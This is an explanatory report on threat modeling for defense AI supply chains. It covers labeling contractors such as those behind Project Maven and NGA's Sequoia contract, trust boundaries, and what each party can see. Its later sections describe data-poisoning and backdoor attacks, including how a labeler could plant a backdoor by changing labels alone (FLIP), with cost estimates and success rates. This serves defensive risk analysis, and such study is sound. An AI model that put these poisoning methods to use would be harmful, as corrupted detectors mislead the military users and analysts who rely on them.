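# Threat modeling for data labeling and model supply chains in defense AI programs

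## What is a defense AI supply chain, and what does a threat model of it contain?

A defense AI supply chain is the set of organizations, people, data, models, software and equipment from which a military obtains a working machine-learning system. One company rarely does all the work. The prime contractor holds the contract with the government and is responsible for its subcontractors, some of which label data or supply a ready-made model. The government often provides the images or text for training. Suppliers are grouped into tiers by their distance from the government. The prime contractor is the first tier, its subcontractors are the second, and so on.

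A threat model of a defense AI supply chain is a structured account of what the chain's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, what access they would use, what effect the attack would have, and how likely it is. Programmers have long made threat models for ordinary software. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, starts from that practice. It explains that machine learning makes threat modeling harder because attackers can work through the data and the trained model as well as the code, and because so many parties contribute that responsibility for a failure becomes hard to assign.

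### The stages of one pipeline

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an army wants software that finds military vehicles in aerial photographs, draws a box around each one and gives it a label such as "truck", "tank" or "rocket launcher". The work passes through several stages, each a single step with one responsible party.

The supply chain begins with collection, when government aircraft take the photographs. A government program office then selects some of them and gives them to the prime contractor for use in the contract. Such data is called government-furnished data, and the government is responsible for it.

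The software can't learn from a photograph alone which shape is a tank, so the next step is labeling. The prime sends the images to a labeler, here a second-tier company, whose workers draw a box around each vehicle and pick its name from a fixed list. The labeler returns a plain file that lists, for each image, every box's corners and vehicle name.

The prime starts with a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained, in this case on everyday photographs, because training a model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing. The supplier is responsible for the pretraining, while the prime is responsible for its choice of model. The prime's engineers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data for a particular task. They set some labeled images aside for testing and train on the rest. This produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how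 the model turns an image into boxes and names.

At integration, the prime contractor puts the weights into the program that an analyst will use, often after compressing them to fit a smaller computer. Compression can affect security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites work on language models in which a model looked harmless at full precision but not after compression.

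The last stage is acceptance testing. A government test team runs the detector on images whose contents the team already knows, counts the vehicles it found, missed and misidentified, and decides whether to accept the detector.

Real programs have more tiers and include parties that cannot see one another's work. They also repeat stages of the life cycle. The Department of Defense (2025) warns in its cybersecurity tailoring guide for AI that the life cycle is not necessarily linear, since new training data or an added model can change a system already in operation.

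### How this differs from an ordinary software supply chain

A reviewer can read the instructions a programmer writes for ordinary software, but a machine learning system learns its behavior from data. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, treats this as the first thing to understand about securing such systems, and it counts data as a critical supply chain component in its own right.

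The arithmetic of training shows where a bad label goes. For each image the training program compares the model's answer with the label and adjusts every weight a little, by a rule of this form:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the label, ∂L/∂w is how fast L changes when that weight changes, and η is a small step size. The label enters the calculation only through L. If a worker has labeled a rocket launcher "truck", the program runs exactly as it would on a correct label, and it shifts a very large number of weights by tiny amounts toward the answer "truck". An inspector will find the training program correct and will see only numbers in the weights file. The Coalition for Secure AI describes the model's knowledge as distributed across its weights, whereas a conventional program keeps sensitive information in specific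 places. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that an organization may be unable to audit weights the way it can often audit open-source code.

Software deliveries are usually checked with a digital signature or a checksum (a short number computed from a file, which changes if the file does). These confirm that a file is the one its source released, but they do not detect changes made before release, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out in guidance issued jointly with agencies of seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency. For example, if a labeler signs a corrupted file, the signature will still be valid.

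Some of these threats are familiar. The detector contains ordinary software with ordinary flaws, and Sherman (2025) argues in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief, that many risks to AI data are risks to data generally, which access controls, monitoring and encryption already deal with. Sherman's exceptions are poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks, which those measures do not adequately address. A person can find a wrong label by comparing it with its image, but nobody can read the label's effect once training is over. Inspection after training therefore cannot fully replace inspection before it. However, looking at every image again before training means paying for much of the labeling twice.

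### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data or labels to change what the trained model does. If a tired worker mislabels a launcher by mistake, that is not poisoning, although the resulting detector may be just as wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accordingly does not match low-quality data to any attack in the NIST taxonomy.

In label-only poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call label flipping, an attacker changes the labels but not the images. Wrong labels scattered across the whole dataset make the detector worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues report that this may require changing a large share of the training data, and that it usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Wrong labels confined to one kind of vehicle, however, may barely change overall accuracy. They also describe attacks on a chosen subgroup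 of the data, which require altering only a small number of examples, in proportion to the subgroup's size. If launchers are rare in the images, an attacker targeting only launchers needs to change few labels.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The first published case, according to Vassilev and colleagues, was BadNets in 2017. BadNets added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, so a trigger can be a physical object. For the vehicle detector, it might be a shape painted on a roof. The detector would label launchers with the shape as trucks but identify other launchers correctly, so an acceptance test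 on photographs of vehicles without the shape would not reveal the backdoor.

A backdoor requires more of the attacker, who has to influence the training and later place the trigger in front of the camera. The second step would not be hard for an army, which can paint the trigger on its own vehicles. A supplier who controls the weights or the training code can also plant a backdoor without touching the program's data.

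### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security specialists sort harm under three headings, and the vehicle detector gives an example of each.

Harm to integrity means the system produces wrong output to the attacker's advantage, such as reporting a launcher as a truck. Harm to confidentiality means somebody obtains information they should not have. A copy of the images leaked from the labeler would show which sites the aircraft photographed and how much detail the cameras can resolve. Even the list of vehicle names has some value to an enemy. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, includes finding out which objects a model can detect, since this helps an attacker design a targeted attack. Harm to availability means the system is not there when people need it. If a saboteur corrupts so many labels that the test team rejects the detector, the unit waiting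 for it will not receive it.

The NIST taxonomy uses "privacy" for what most security documents call confidentiality. The Department of Defense says confidentiality and integrity are often the main objectives for AI systems, and adds availability because forces in operations depend on timely information. The importance of each objective depends on the mission. For example, a leak would do little harm to a program that trains on published photographs, but a false label could harm it as much as any other program.

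### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts with assets, the things worth protecting. For the detector, these are the images, the labels, the list of names, the weights and the images set aside for testing. People easily forget the test images, although every later judgment about the detector depends on them.

The threat model next lists the adversaries and their goals. A foreign intelligence service may want to keep launchers from appearing on the analyst's screen, or it may prefer to copy the images and leave the detector working. A criminal may want something to sell. These goals require different access, so the threat model also records what each party can read and change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control over training data, labels, model weights, source code and the inputs at the time of use, as well as the ability to query the model. In the example, the government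 office controls the images, the labeler controls the labels, and the model supplier controls the starting weights. The prime controls nearly everything. The enemy in the field needs no contract to control what is in front of the camera.

A threat model treats what an attacker knows separately from what it controls. In the NIST taxonomy, an attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the data and the model, and black-box if it has almost none. A labeler falls in between because it sees the images and the names but probably not the model.

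A trust boundary is a point where data, code or a model passes from one party's control to another's. Fine-tuning and integration are two stages with no trust boundary between them if the prime does both. Labeling is one stage with a boundary on either side. The data flow of the example, put into words, looks like this:

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Main worry for the program |
|---|---|---|
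| Government to prime | Aerial images | Unrepresentative or altered images |
| Prime to labeler | Copies of the images, the list of names | A leak |
| Labeler to prime | Boxes and names | False labels |
| Model supplier to prime | Weights and the code that loads them | A backdoor, or malware in the file |
| Prime to government | The finished detector | Any fault from an earlier stage |

Images go out to the labeler and labels come back, and the two crossings need different protection. Encryption protects the images in transit but doesn't prevent false labels in the returned file. The table also doesn't show what happens if the test team's answers come from the same labeler as the training labels. A consistent false label will then appear in both, and the detector will score well for repeating it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes more generally that a comparison against reference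 data is invalid if an attacker has compromised the reference data too.

The last two parts are likelihood and consequence. Likelihood includes whether an adversary wants to act, whether it can get the access, and whether the alteration would survive the checks on the way to the finished system. These are hard to quantify when some stages cannot be observed. Consequence depends on how the system is used. A missed launcher does less harm if an analyst reviews every photograph than if the analyst sees only those the detector has flagged.

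An entry in the finished threat model might read as follows. The asset is the set of launcher labels. The adversary is an intelligence service that has recruited one worker at the labeler. The access is the ability to change labels in that worker's share of the images, and the false labels cross from the labeler to the prime. The effect is that the detector reports some launchers as trucks. The likelihood depends on facts the prime may not have, such as how many people check each label and whether the labeler has passed part of the work to another company.

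### What ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy supply

Threat modelers can take their list of possible attacks from ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS and modeled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of conventional cyberattacks. MITRE bases the entries on observed attacks and on demonstrations by security teams. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as gaining first access or stealing data. Each tactic includes techniques for achieving it. One technique, AI Supply Chain Compromise, covers hardware, software, data and models, among other things. According to its entry on data, private datasets often require outside labeling services, and an adversary can poison a dataset by modifying the labels those services produce.

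ATLAS also rates how far each technique has moved from theory into practice. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and a new filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. MITRE rates the entry for data "Realized", but that entry also covers tampering with public datasets and conventional malware hidden in data, so the rating is not evidence that anyone has corrupted a dataset through a hired labeler.

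The NIST taxonomy defines terms, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and reviews defenses and their known limits. The Department of Defense relies heavily on ATLAS to match threats to security controls, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre labels its risks with NIST's codes.

Neither work gives a program a basis for deciding which supplier to trust. The ATLAS entry on labeling does not distinguish between a vetted firm with its own staff and an anonymous crowd working through a website. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how organizations should decide about using AI systems in light of the attacks they describe, and they make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable. A program can use a catalog to fill in the access and effect columns of a threat model, but the likelihood column requires facts about particular companies. ODNI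 leaves it to the user of an outside service to assess how likely the provider is to exploit its access.

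## Who handles the data and the model, and how much can each party see?

### Project Maven in 2017

The Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 to find cars, buildings and people in drone imagery, a task similar to the hypothetical vehicle detector's. The program's primary support contractor was ECS Federal, a technology staffing firm in Virginia. Cornillie's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD* reports that ECS had held that role since September 2017 and that three research and development contracts had brought it more than $364 million.

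Google worked under the prime contractor ECS. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that this arrangement obscured Google's role from the public, and a follow-up by The Intercept (2018) said that Google had sought to conceal the contract this way. Subcontracting is common in defense, though, and makes a company less visible to outsiders whether or not anyone intends that.

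In October 2017, Google passed part of the work down again, sending raw images and labeling instructions to CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight), which ran a website where people around the world signed up for small paid tasks. According to emails obtained by The Intercept, the work produced results within about a month, as engineers wrote better guidelines for the workers. ECS was the first tier, Google the second and CrowdFlower the third, with individual workers below that.

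An account executive at Figure Eight confirmed to The Intercept that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The executive said customers could show their names but mostly stayed anonymous. One former worker recalled that tasks usually came with a reason, such as helping machines recognize a product, but not the name of the company that would receive the data.

The Intercept lists Russia, Venezuela, Indonesia and the United States among the countries where the platform had many users, but it does not show where the people who labeled Maven's images were. A threat model can therefore record that the platform was open to workers in Russia, but not that any of them saw a Maven image. The article also does not establish how sensitive the images were, whether the government had supplied them, or whether ECS or the Department knew that a crowd was labeling them. A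 program office would need all of these facts to judge the risk.

The case of Clarifai, another supplier, shows how much the program office depended on suppliers to report breaches. The startup had a separate six-month Maven contract worth $7 million. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018) relayed a Wired story that someone in Russia had hacked Clarifai and that the company had not immediately informed the Department. SC Magazine adds that an internal incident report described malware in November 2017 that might have exposed code and customer data. A former employee, Air Force captain Amy Liu, sued Clarifai, alleging that the company fired her for asking it to report the breach. Clarifai replied that government customers did not use its infrastructure, and that it had notified customers after an outside audit and had also told the relevant team at the Department.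 The accounts are compatible if the Department heard only after the audit, in which case the program office would have spent some time unaware of a possible breach at a supplier.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined how the Maven team supervised its suppliers. The program had three contracts with ECS and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. MeriTalk reports that the evaluation found officials had monitored these agreements in line with federal rules. Defense One (2022) reports that it also criticized the team for never putting its approach to oversight in writing, which raised the risk of lapses as the program grew and staff changed. An office that follows every rule on its direct contracts can still know little about a company two tiers down the supply chain.

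Google did not renew its contract. An email that The Intercept (2019) obtained said that a technology company would take over the work, but did not name the company.

### From Scale AI to Sequoia

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over Maven in 2022. Scale AI, a large commercial labeling company, was involved by then. On July 29, 2024, NGA gave Scale AI a "bridge" contract, which keeps a service running until a longer contract is ready. NGA's *Contract Announcements* (2024) lists it as a one-year contract for Maven labels at a fixed price of $24 million.

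CrowdFlower had been at the third tier, while Scale was a prime contractor. The agency could therefore write requirements for the labeler directly and ask it questions without going through two other companies.

The long contract was Sequoia, which NGA (2024) announced in September 2024 as a single award of up to $708 million over up to seven years, its largest labeling effort to date. The labels would serve Maven and other programs across the agency and the Department of Defense. Spending the full amount over seven years would average about $101 million a year, four times the price of the bridge contract, but the agency could order less.

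Enabled Intelligence, founded in 2020 and based in Falls Church, Virginia, won the contract in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported that Enabled Intelligence had beaten Scale, and that the award became public only in November, after a government shutdown. The seven-year contract has a three-year base period and one four-year option, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*. The company will label aircraft and other military equipment, wildfire damage, and changes in coastlines.

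Enabled Intelligence does all its labeling in-house, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*, which put its staff at more than 130. The workforce doubled in the last week of October 2025 and doubled again by early November. A year later, Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026) reported 150 employees in Virginia. The two figures are most consistent if the 130 already included the new hires, in which case roughly three quarters of the staff had been there for a few weeks when the work began. Many recruits come through short training courses that the company runs with Melwood (2025), a nonprofit that employs and trains people with disabilities. In these courses, they practice marking vehicles, aircraft and railway tracks in satellite images.

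Enabled Intelligence's advertisement for a labeler, *Geospatial AI Data Annotator*, requires US citizenship, work at the Falls Church office and eligibility for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. Scale AI's advertisement, *Data Labeling Quality Specialist* (2024), offered $18 to $24 an hour for contract work in St. Louis and asked for the ability to obtain a Secret clearance, one level lower. Neither requires applicants to have a clearance already. Enabled Intelligence's labelers handle both unclassified and classified data, so some may start on the unclassified data while their clearance investigation is under way, but this is unclear from the advertisement.

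Outsiders can't read the contract that would answer such questions. HigherGov's *SEQUOIA (Formerly known as AI/ML Data Labeling)* (2024), a copy of the public notice, shows that NGA posted the request for proposals, its first amendment and the answers to bidders' questions on a classified website. The nearest public substitute is NGA's *Classified Work Performance Security Requirements* (2025), which the agency attached to a different solicitation. Sequoia's terms may be stricter or looser.

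Under that language, people doing top secret work need an active clearance and may have to take a polygraph test. People without a clearance may do unclassified work if an official approves in writing, and foreign nationals also need written approval for it. The agency can order the removal of unauthorized subcontractors. A flow-down clause requires the prime contractor to impose the rules for protecting sensitive unclassified information on its subcontractors. The contractor must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours and run a program to detect insider threats. Nearly all of these terms govern who may see information and how they must protect it. They include no requirement to record which worker made which label, or to check that a cleared worker labels correctly.

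Sequoia also has subcontractors. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* quotes Enabled Intelligence's list of partners as BAE Systems, Vantor, Whiteboard Federal "and others", so the public list is incomplete. In August 2026, after the award, Enabled Intelligence added Seekr, an AI company, as a subcontractor across its national security work. Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, reports that Seekr will build AI agents to speed up both the labeling and the quality checks. A threat model from the date of the award would omit a party that can now influence both the labels and the checks meant to catch bad ones.

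Under its former name, Maxar Intelligence, Vantor used a very different workforce. It owned GeoHIVE, which posted tasks on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026) describes marking wildlife and solar panels for GeoHIVE, and later footpaths and tire tracks in a desert that the instructions called border crossings. Kauffman found that Maxar held contracts with the Department of Defense, but the account does not show that the military used those labels, and there is no sign that crowd workers work on Sequoia. Scale likewise has annotators trained for defense work in St. Louis and a separate crowd platform that pays contributors by the task. A program that knows which company labeled its data therefore still needs to ask which of that company's workforces did the labeling.

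### One vetted labeler for many programs

Concentrating the work in one vetted company gives the government several things it lacked in 2017. It knows who employs the labelers and where they work, and they are citizens it can investigate. One company is also more likely to apply the same definition of "launcher" to every image, and the images cross fewer trust boundaries. This arrangement protects confidentiality much better than an anonymous crowd does.

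Integrity is harder to judge, because Sequoia creates the conditions for a common-cause compromise, in which one compromise affects several stages or programs because they share a supplier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten programs need labels and any labeling company has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If each program has its own labeler and the compromises are independent, the chance that at least one program gets corrupted labels is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If all ten share one labeler, the chance that any program gets corrupted labels is only 2%, but a compromise may then affect all ten.

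The average number of affected programs is at most 0.2 a year in both cases, but the failures are distributed differently. Ten simultaneous failures are probably worse for a military than ten separate ones, because analysts then can't use one system to check another. The 2% can also change. Vetting should lower it, but a single supplier of labels for targeting software is a more attractive target than any one of ten small suppliers, and anyone can look up this supplier's address, staff numbers and job requirements.

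Relying on one labeler also removes an inexpensive way to find errors. When two companies label the same images independently, they will disagree wherever one of them is wrong, and someone can review those images. With only one company, the agency has to pay for a second opinion or rely on the company's own figures. Enabled Intelligence is said to deliver about 95% accuracy, but the public announcements do not include how it measures accuracy or which objects are in the other 5%. A deliberate error may look the same as an honest one, which complicates the analysis of what labelers can do to a model.

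The Department as a whole still has a second large labeler. Scale signed an agreement with the Pentagon's AI office in September 2025 with a ceiling of $100 million. The first project was a $40.7 million commitment to provide AI-ready data, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, announced a ceiling of $500 million. Harris, Scale's head of defense, lists labeling radar and infrared images for target recognition among the company's services. The concentration is therefore within Sequoia's customers, and a program could buy a second opinion from Scale.

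A labeler's ownership can change. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, and Google soon cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy, priorities and data. Google evidently thought that a labeler sees enough to reveal a customer's plans, and the same concern applies to military customers.

### What the Appen contracts show

In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reported on Appen, an Australian labeling company with a much larger and more scattered workforce. Appen claims to have a million workers who speak over 500 languages. The report, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), is based on contracts and on interviews with workers and nine former managers. The contracts and the interviews support different conclusions.

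The contracts show that US military agencies awarded Appen $17 million between 2005 and 2020 for language projects. Three were subcontracts from 2015 to 2017, worth $287,500 together, to supply language data files for a "tactical language interpreter". One of these mentions the Rivet Joint, an aircraft that intercepts communications, and the reporters put the Rivet Joint work at $145,000. Two other contracts mention Somali. One was for a database of transcribed Somali telephone conversations for building speech recognition, and the other was for an Air Force research project on processing speech and audio. The reporters found nothing to connect the Somali contracts with the aircraft. They also could not establish whether Appen's data went into software that processed intercepts, was used to test a new capability, or was used to train the crew.

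The workers' accounts concern their own tasks. A worker given the pseudonym Ismail transcribed Somali audio for Appen at various times between 2015 and 2018 while living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. The recordings included news reports and public meetings, and Ismail and friends used to ask one another what the recordings were for. Even the project manager's name was hidden from them. A former manager of Somali teams knew that some projects were for military agencies but often did not know how the client would use the data.

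Ismail's Somali transcripts may have gone to the US military, since Appen sold it Somali speech data, but no document links the two. Appen also had civilian customers for such data, and it did not answer the reporters' questions. Most of the military units that received freedom of information requests did not reply or said they had no relevant records, and one sent 720 entirely blacked-out pages. Britain's Ministry of Defence, which flies three Rivet Joints of its own, declined to comment.

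If neither the worker nor the team manager knows which client received a transcript, a military customer that later finds a fault may struggle to trace it to a person. Workers who don't know that a task is military have less reason to tamper with it, but that protection is weak if a worker recognizes the subject from the material, as Kauffman did. Workers' ignorance also doesn't stop the material from leaking.

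Other countries' AI systems come from similar supply chains. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes an earlier investigation by the same newsroom into workers in East Africa and South Asia who had unknowingly helped build AI systems used to suppress dissent in Russia.

### Commercial models bring their own suppliers

Maven's early suppliers built models for a particular task. Defense users now also get large commercial models, often from a company that did not train them. Scale sells a platform on which government staff can fine-tune, test and deploy generative models on classified networks. Any part of the Department can start a project under Scale's agreement without a new competition. This is quicker, but it removes one occasion when an official would ask bidders about their suppliers.

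Cloud companies can also handle the data or the model. The Next Web's *Scale AI wins $500m Pentagon contract* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed deals for classified networks in the same week in May 2026. The *Project Maven* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Palantir, Anduril and Amazon Web Services among the companies that joined Maven after Google, along with Anthropic, which it says withdrew in 2026. Public documents rarely show which version of which model runs under a given contract.

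A commercial model also has a labeling chain. People write sample answers, rank the model's replies and test it for harmful output, and the developer uses their judgments in training. Using public sources, Silva found in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 outside companies for this work. Amazon alone appeared to use 18. Silva says the list is probably incomplete and notes that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which labeling services they had used for their models.

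A program can therefore have cleared citizens labeling its own images in Virginia while it fine-tunes a model that thousands of unknown people helped shape. These people have less access than a labeler on the program, because each contributes a tiny part of a general-purpose model and has no way of knowing which military will use it. The developer has far more access because it controls the weights. A clearance requirement in the labeling contract covers neither the developer nor these contributors.

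### What hides the rest

Classification hides Sequoia's terms from the public. It also limits what people inside a program can see, because a cleared person sees only what the job requires. A program can sometimes widen access by clearing one more person, such as a tester. In commercial chains, the usual reason for limiting access is trade secrecy. Tech Policy Press reports that labelers often see only a project's nickname and must sign nondisclosure agreements. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025) cites experts who say that contracts often limit what the labeling firms may disclose. A buyer with enough money can negotiate to see more.

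The contract structure hid CrowdFlower from the Department, whose agreement was with ECS. Any right to information about the third tier had to come through two companies' contracts. Other gaps come from indifference, when a party could find out but doesn't ask. Figure Eight let customers identify themselves to workers, but most did not bother, and the Maven team supervised contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars without documenting how it did so. Indifference is the easiest of the four causes to remedy, since asking may be enough.

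Under Sequoia, the agency buys the labels itself and can give them to whichever company builds a model. That company receives them as government-furnished data, although a contractor made them. It may have no contract with the labeler and no right to question it.

Test teams are the least documented party. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut department-wide testing and evaluation of major weapons systems, which leaves fewer people to ask where a model's labels came from. The table's entries are generalizations from the cases above or, where those cases leave gaps, inferences. The rows for the model supplier and the test team rely most on inference.

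| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see | What hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program office | The images it supplies, its direct contracts, the delivered system and its test results | Lower-tier suppliers, who labeled which image, how a commercial model was trained | Contract structure; trade secrecy for the commercial model; indifference if it never asked |
| Prime contractor | The images and labels it receives, its own fine-tuning, the final weights | The labeling firm's individual workers and corrections, the model's original training data, some operational uses | Contract structure; trade secrecy; classification of the uses |
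| Labeling firm | The images, the instructions, each worker's labels, its own quality checks | The trained model, data from other suppliers, often the final use | Classification in cleared work; the client's trade secrecy in commercial work |
| Individual labeler | The assigned images or recordings and the instructions | Most other workers' labels, the model, and on a crowd platform the client and purpose | Classification in cleared work; trade secrecy and indifference on crowd platforms |
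| Model supplier | Its weights, training data and direct labeling vendors | The program's images, the fine-tuned version, use on classified networks, often its vendors' individual workers | Classification; contract structure when an integrator stands in between |
| Test team | The delivered system, the test images and the expected answers | Who produced the expected answers, the training labels and their history, the original training of the model | Contract structure; trade secrecy; indifference if the test plan does not ask for them |

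## What can a labeling contractor do to a model, by malice or by error?

A labeler can harm a program by returning wrong labels or by leaking the images and instructions. Wrong labels can come from honest error, carelessness, a few malicious workers or a compromised firm.

### Four ways that labels go wrong

A contractor can damage a model through honest error with no access beyond the job itself. Scattered mistakes mostly make a detector a little worse at everything, but a misunderstanding that all the workers share does more damage. If the instructions for the vehicle detector do not cover launchers under camouflage nets, every worker may label them "truck", and the detector will learn to do the same. The net then works like the trigger for an unintended backdoor, and an enemy who discovered this could use it.

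Careless or automated labeling also requires only ordinary access. A worker paid by the task may accept a software tool's suggestions without looking at the images, so the tool's mistakes enter the dataset under many workers' names. This also gives the tool's developer some influence over the labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) tested an extreme case in which one model, the teacher, supplies all the labels used to train another, the student. The researchers first gave the teacher an ordinary backdoor, which worked on 99.8% of triggered images. The student gave the attacker's answer only 0.2% of the time, which is why engineers had considered this arrangement a defense. The researchers then designed teacher labels to transfer a backdoor, and the student learned it. A program that uses automated labels therefore needs to know where the labeling model came from.

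A few malicious workers can change only the labels on images assigned to them. If a hundred workers label equal shares, changing 3% of all labels would take three workers who falsify everything or ten who falsify 30% of their work, and a supervisor who checked even a small sample of that work would notice. Targeting one rare type of vehicle is easier. If the contractor sends all the photographs of one missile base to the same worker, that worker could mislabel most of the launchers in the dataset and label everything else correctly.

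In the fourth case, the firm itself is compromised. Its managers, or an intruder with their passwords, control both the labels and the quality checks. They have all the images, so they can work out which labels are most worth changing, change them after the workers have finished, and send the customer a clean quality report. The customer can't rely on any of the firm's own figures to detect the changes.

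*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors that make a detector misclassify an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there. A labeler could teach a detector each of these behaviors by renaming an object's box, deleting it, or drawing a box around nothing. A deleted box is the easiest to pass off as a mistake, since people often overlook small vehicles in aerial photographs.

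### How changed labels alone can install a backdoor

An attack called FLIP, developed by Jha and colleagues, plants a backdoor by changing some training labels and none of the images. A labeler that returns only a file of boxes and names could therefore plant a backdoor, even if the program trains on its own copy of the images. Such a labeler couldn't carry out attacks like BadNets, in which the attacker pastes the trigger onto training images.

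FLIP exploits the small change that each labeled image makes to a model's weights during training. The attacker first trains models on images that contain the trigger and records how the weights move. The attacker then looks for wrong labels on clean images that would move the weights in nearly the same direction. Each wrong label has very little effect, but a thousand or more bring the customer's model close to the attacker's backdoored one, so that it responds to a trigger that appeared in none of its training images.

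The attacker needs the training images or similar ones, a trigger chosen in advance, and control over a small share of the labels. Jha and colleagues found that the attack still worked without full knowledge of the customer's model, training data and settings. Of the four cases, a compromised firm best fits these requirements, because the labels the attacker needs to control are spread across the dataset and a single worker would handle only a few of them.

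Computing power is not much of an obstacle. The first step in the original experiments was to train 50 models, each for 20 passes through the data. In a later reproduction, 200 passes took about 56 minutes, so at that speed the first step would take one graphics processor roughly five hours. The search for labels adds to this, but the total is small for an intelligence service.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten everyday classes, with 50,000 training images. The attacker wanted the model to classify a truck as a deer whenever the trigger was present. Changing 1,500 labels, or 3%, produced an attack success rate of 99.73% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.57% to 89.47%. Jha and colleagues had reported 99.4% success with 2% of labels changed and a 1.8-point loss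 of accuracy. Dey and Islam took the poisoned truck labels from the original release, but they generated their own for three other pairs of classes, and those attacks succeeded 94% to 99% of the time.

A customer would probably not notice a loss of three points, because it would have no model trained on correct labels for comparison. Of the 1,500 changed labels, which were 3% of the total, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so about a quarter of the trucks had wrong labels. A quality report that gave only the overall label accuracy of 97% would hide this, but accuracy figures for each class would make it obvious.

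The choice of trigger also matters. The one that succeeded was a faint wave pattern across nearly the whole picture, which an enemy in the field can't lay over somebody else's camera image. A small patch is closer to something a soldier could paint on a roof. When Dey and Islam tried a patch, the success rate was only 32.4%, against 99.9% in the original paper. They put it in one corner of the image, while the original attack used all four, so the figures aren't directly comparable. It is still uncertain how well FLIP works with triggers an army could use.

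### A much weaker result on military vehicles

TNO, a Dutch applied research organization, tested poisoning on military vehicle detectors in *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a dataset of 1,456 public images with 2,438 labeled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They blended a small patch into some of the training images, changed those images' labels to "military truck", and fine-tuned two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. This attack requires editing the images, so a labeler that returns only a label file could not carry it out.

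In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) attacked the same family of detectors by changing only the labels. Their trigger was an arrangement of ordinary objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, rather than a patch. The table compares the three studies, which used different measures of performance on clean images. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, and mean average precision is the usual overall score for a detector.

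| Study | What the attacker changed | Share of training data | Attack success rate | Loss on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and Islam, everyday photographs | Labels | 3% | 99.7% | 3.1 points of accuracy |
| Liezenga and colleagues, military vehicles | Images and labels | 20% | 5–10% | 3–7 points of F1 |
| Same | Images and labels | 30% | 17–39% | 8–17 points of F1 |
| Same | Images and labels | 40% | 35–52% | 18–32 points of F1 |
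| Zhao and colleagues, people with umbrellas | Labels | 1.5% | 95–99.7% (averages) | At most 0.9 points of mean average precision |

TNO's highest attack success rate, 52.2%, came with 40% of the data poisoned, and F1 fell from 94.2 to 71.5. Any competent acceptance test would catch that drop. The success rates may also overstate the patch's effect, because the poisoned detectors mistook many clean images for military trucks, often at a similar or higher rate than images with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels, rather than the patch, caused most of the errors. They still consider the lowest success rate at the higher poisoning levels, about 17%, a possible problem in operations.

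TNO's result differs from FLIP's partly because FLIP calculates which labels will have the most effect, while the TNO attack uses the same method on every image it poisons. TNO's task is also harder, because a CIFAR-10 model gives one answer per picture, but a detector has to find and name each object, and the patch sat in a corner of the image, away from the vehicles it was meant to disguise.

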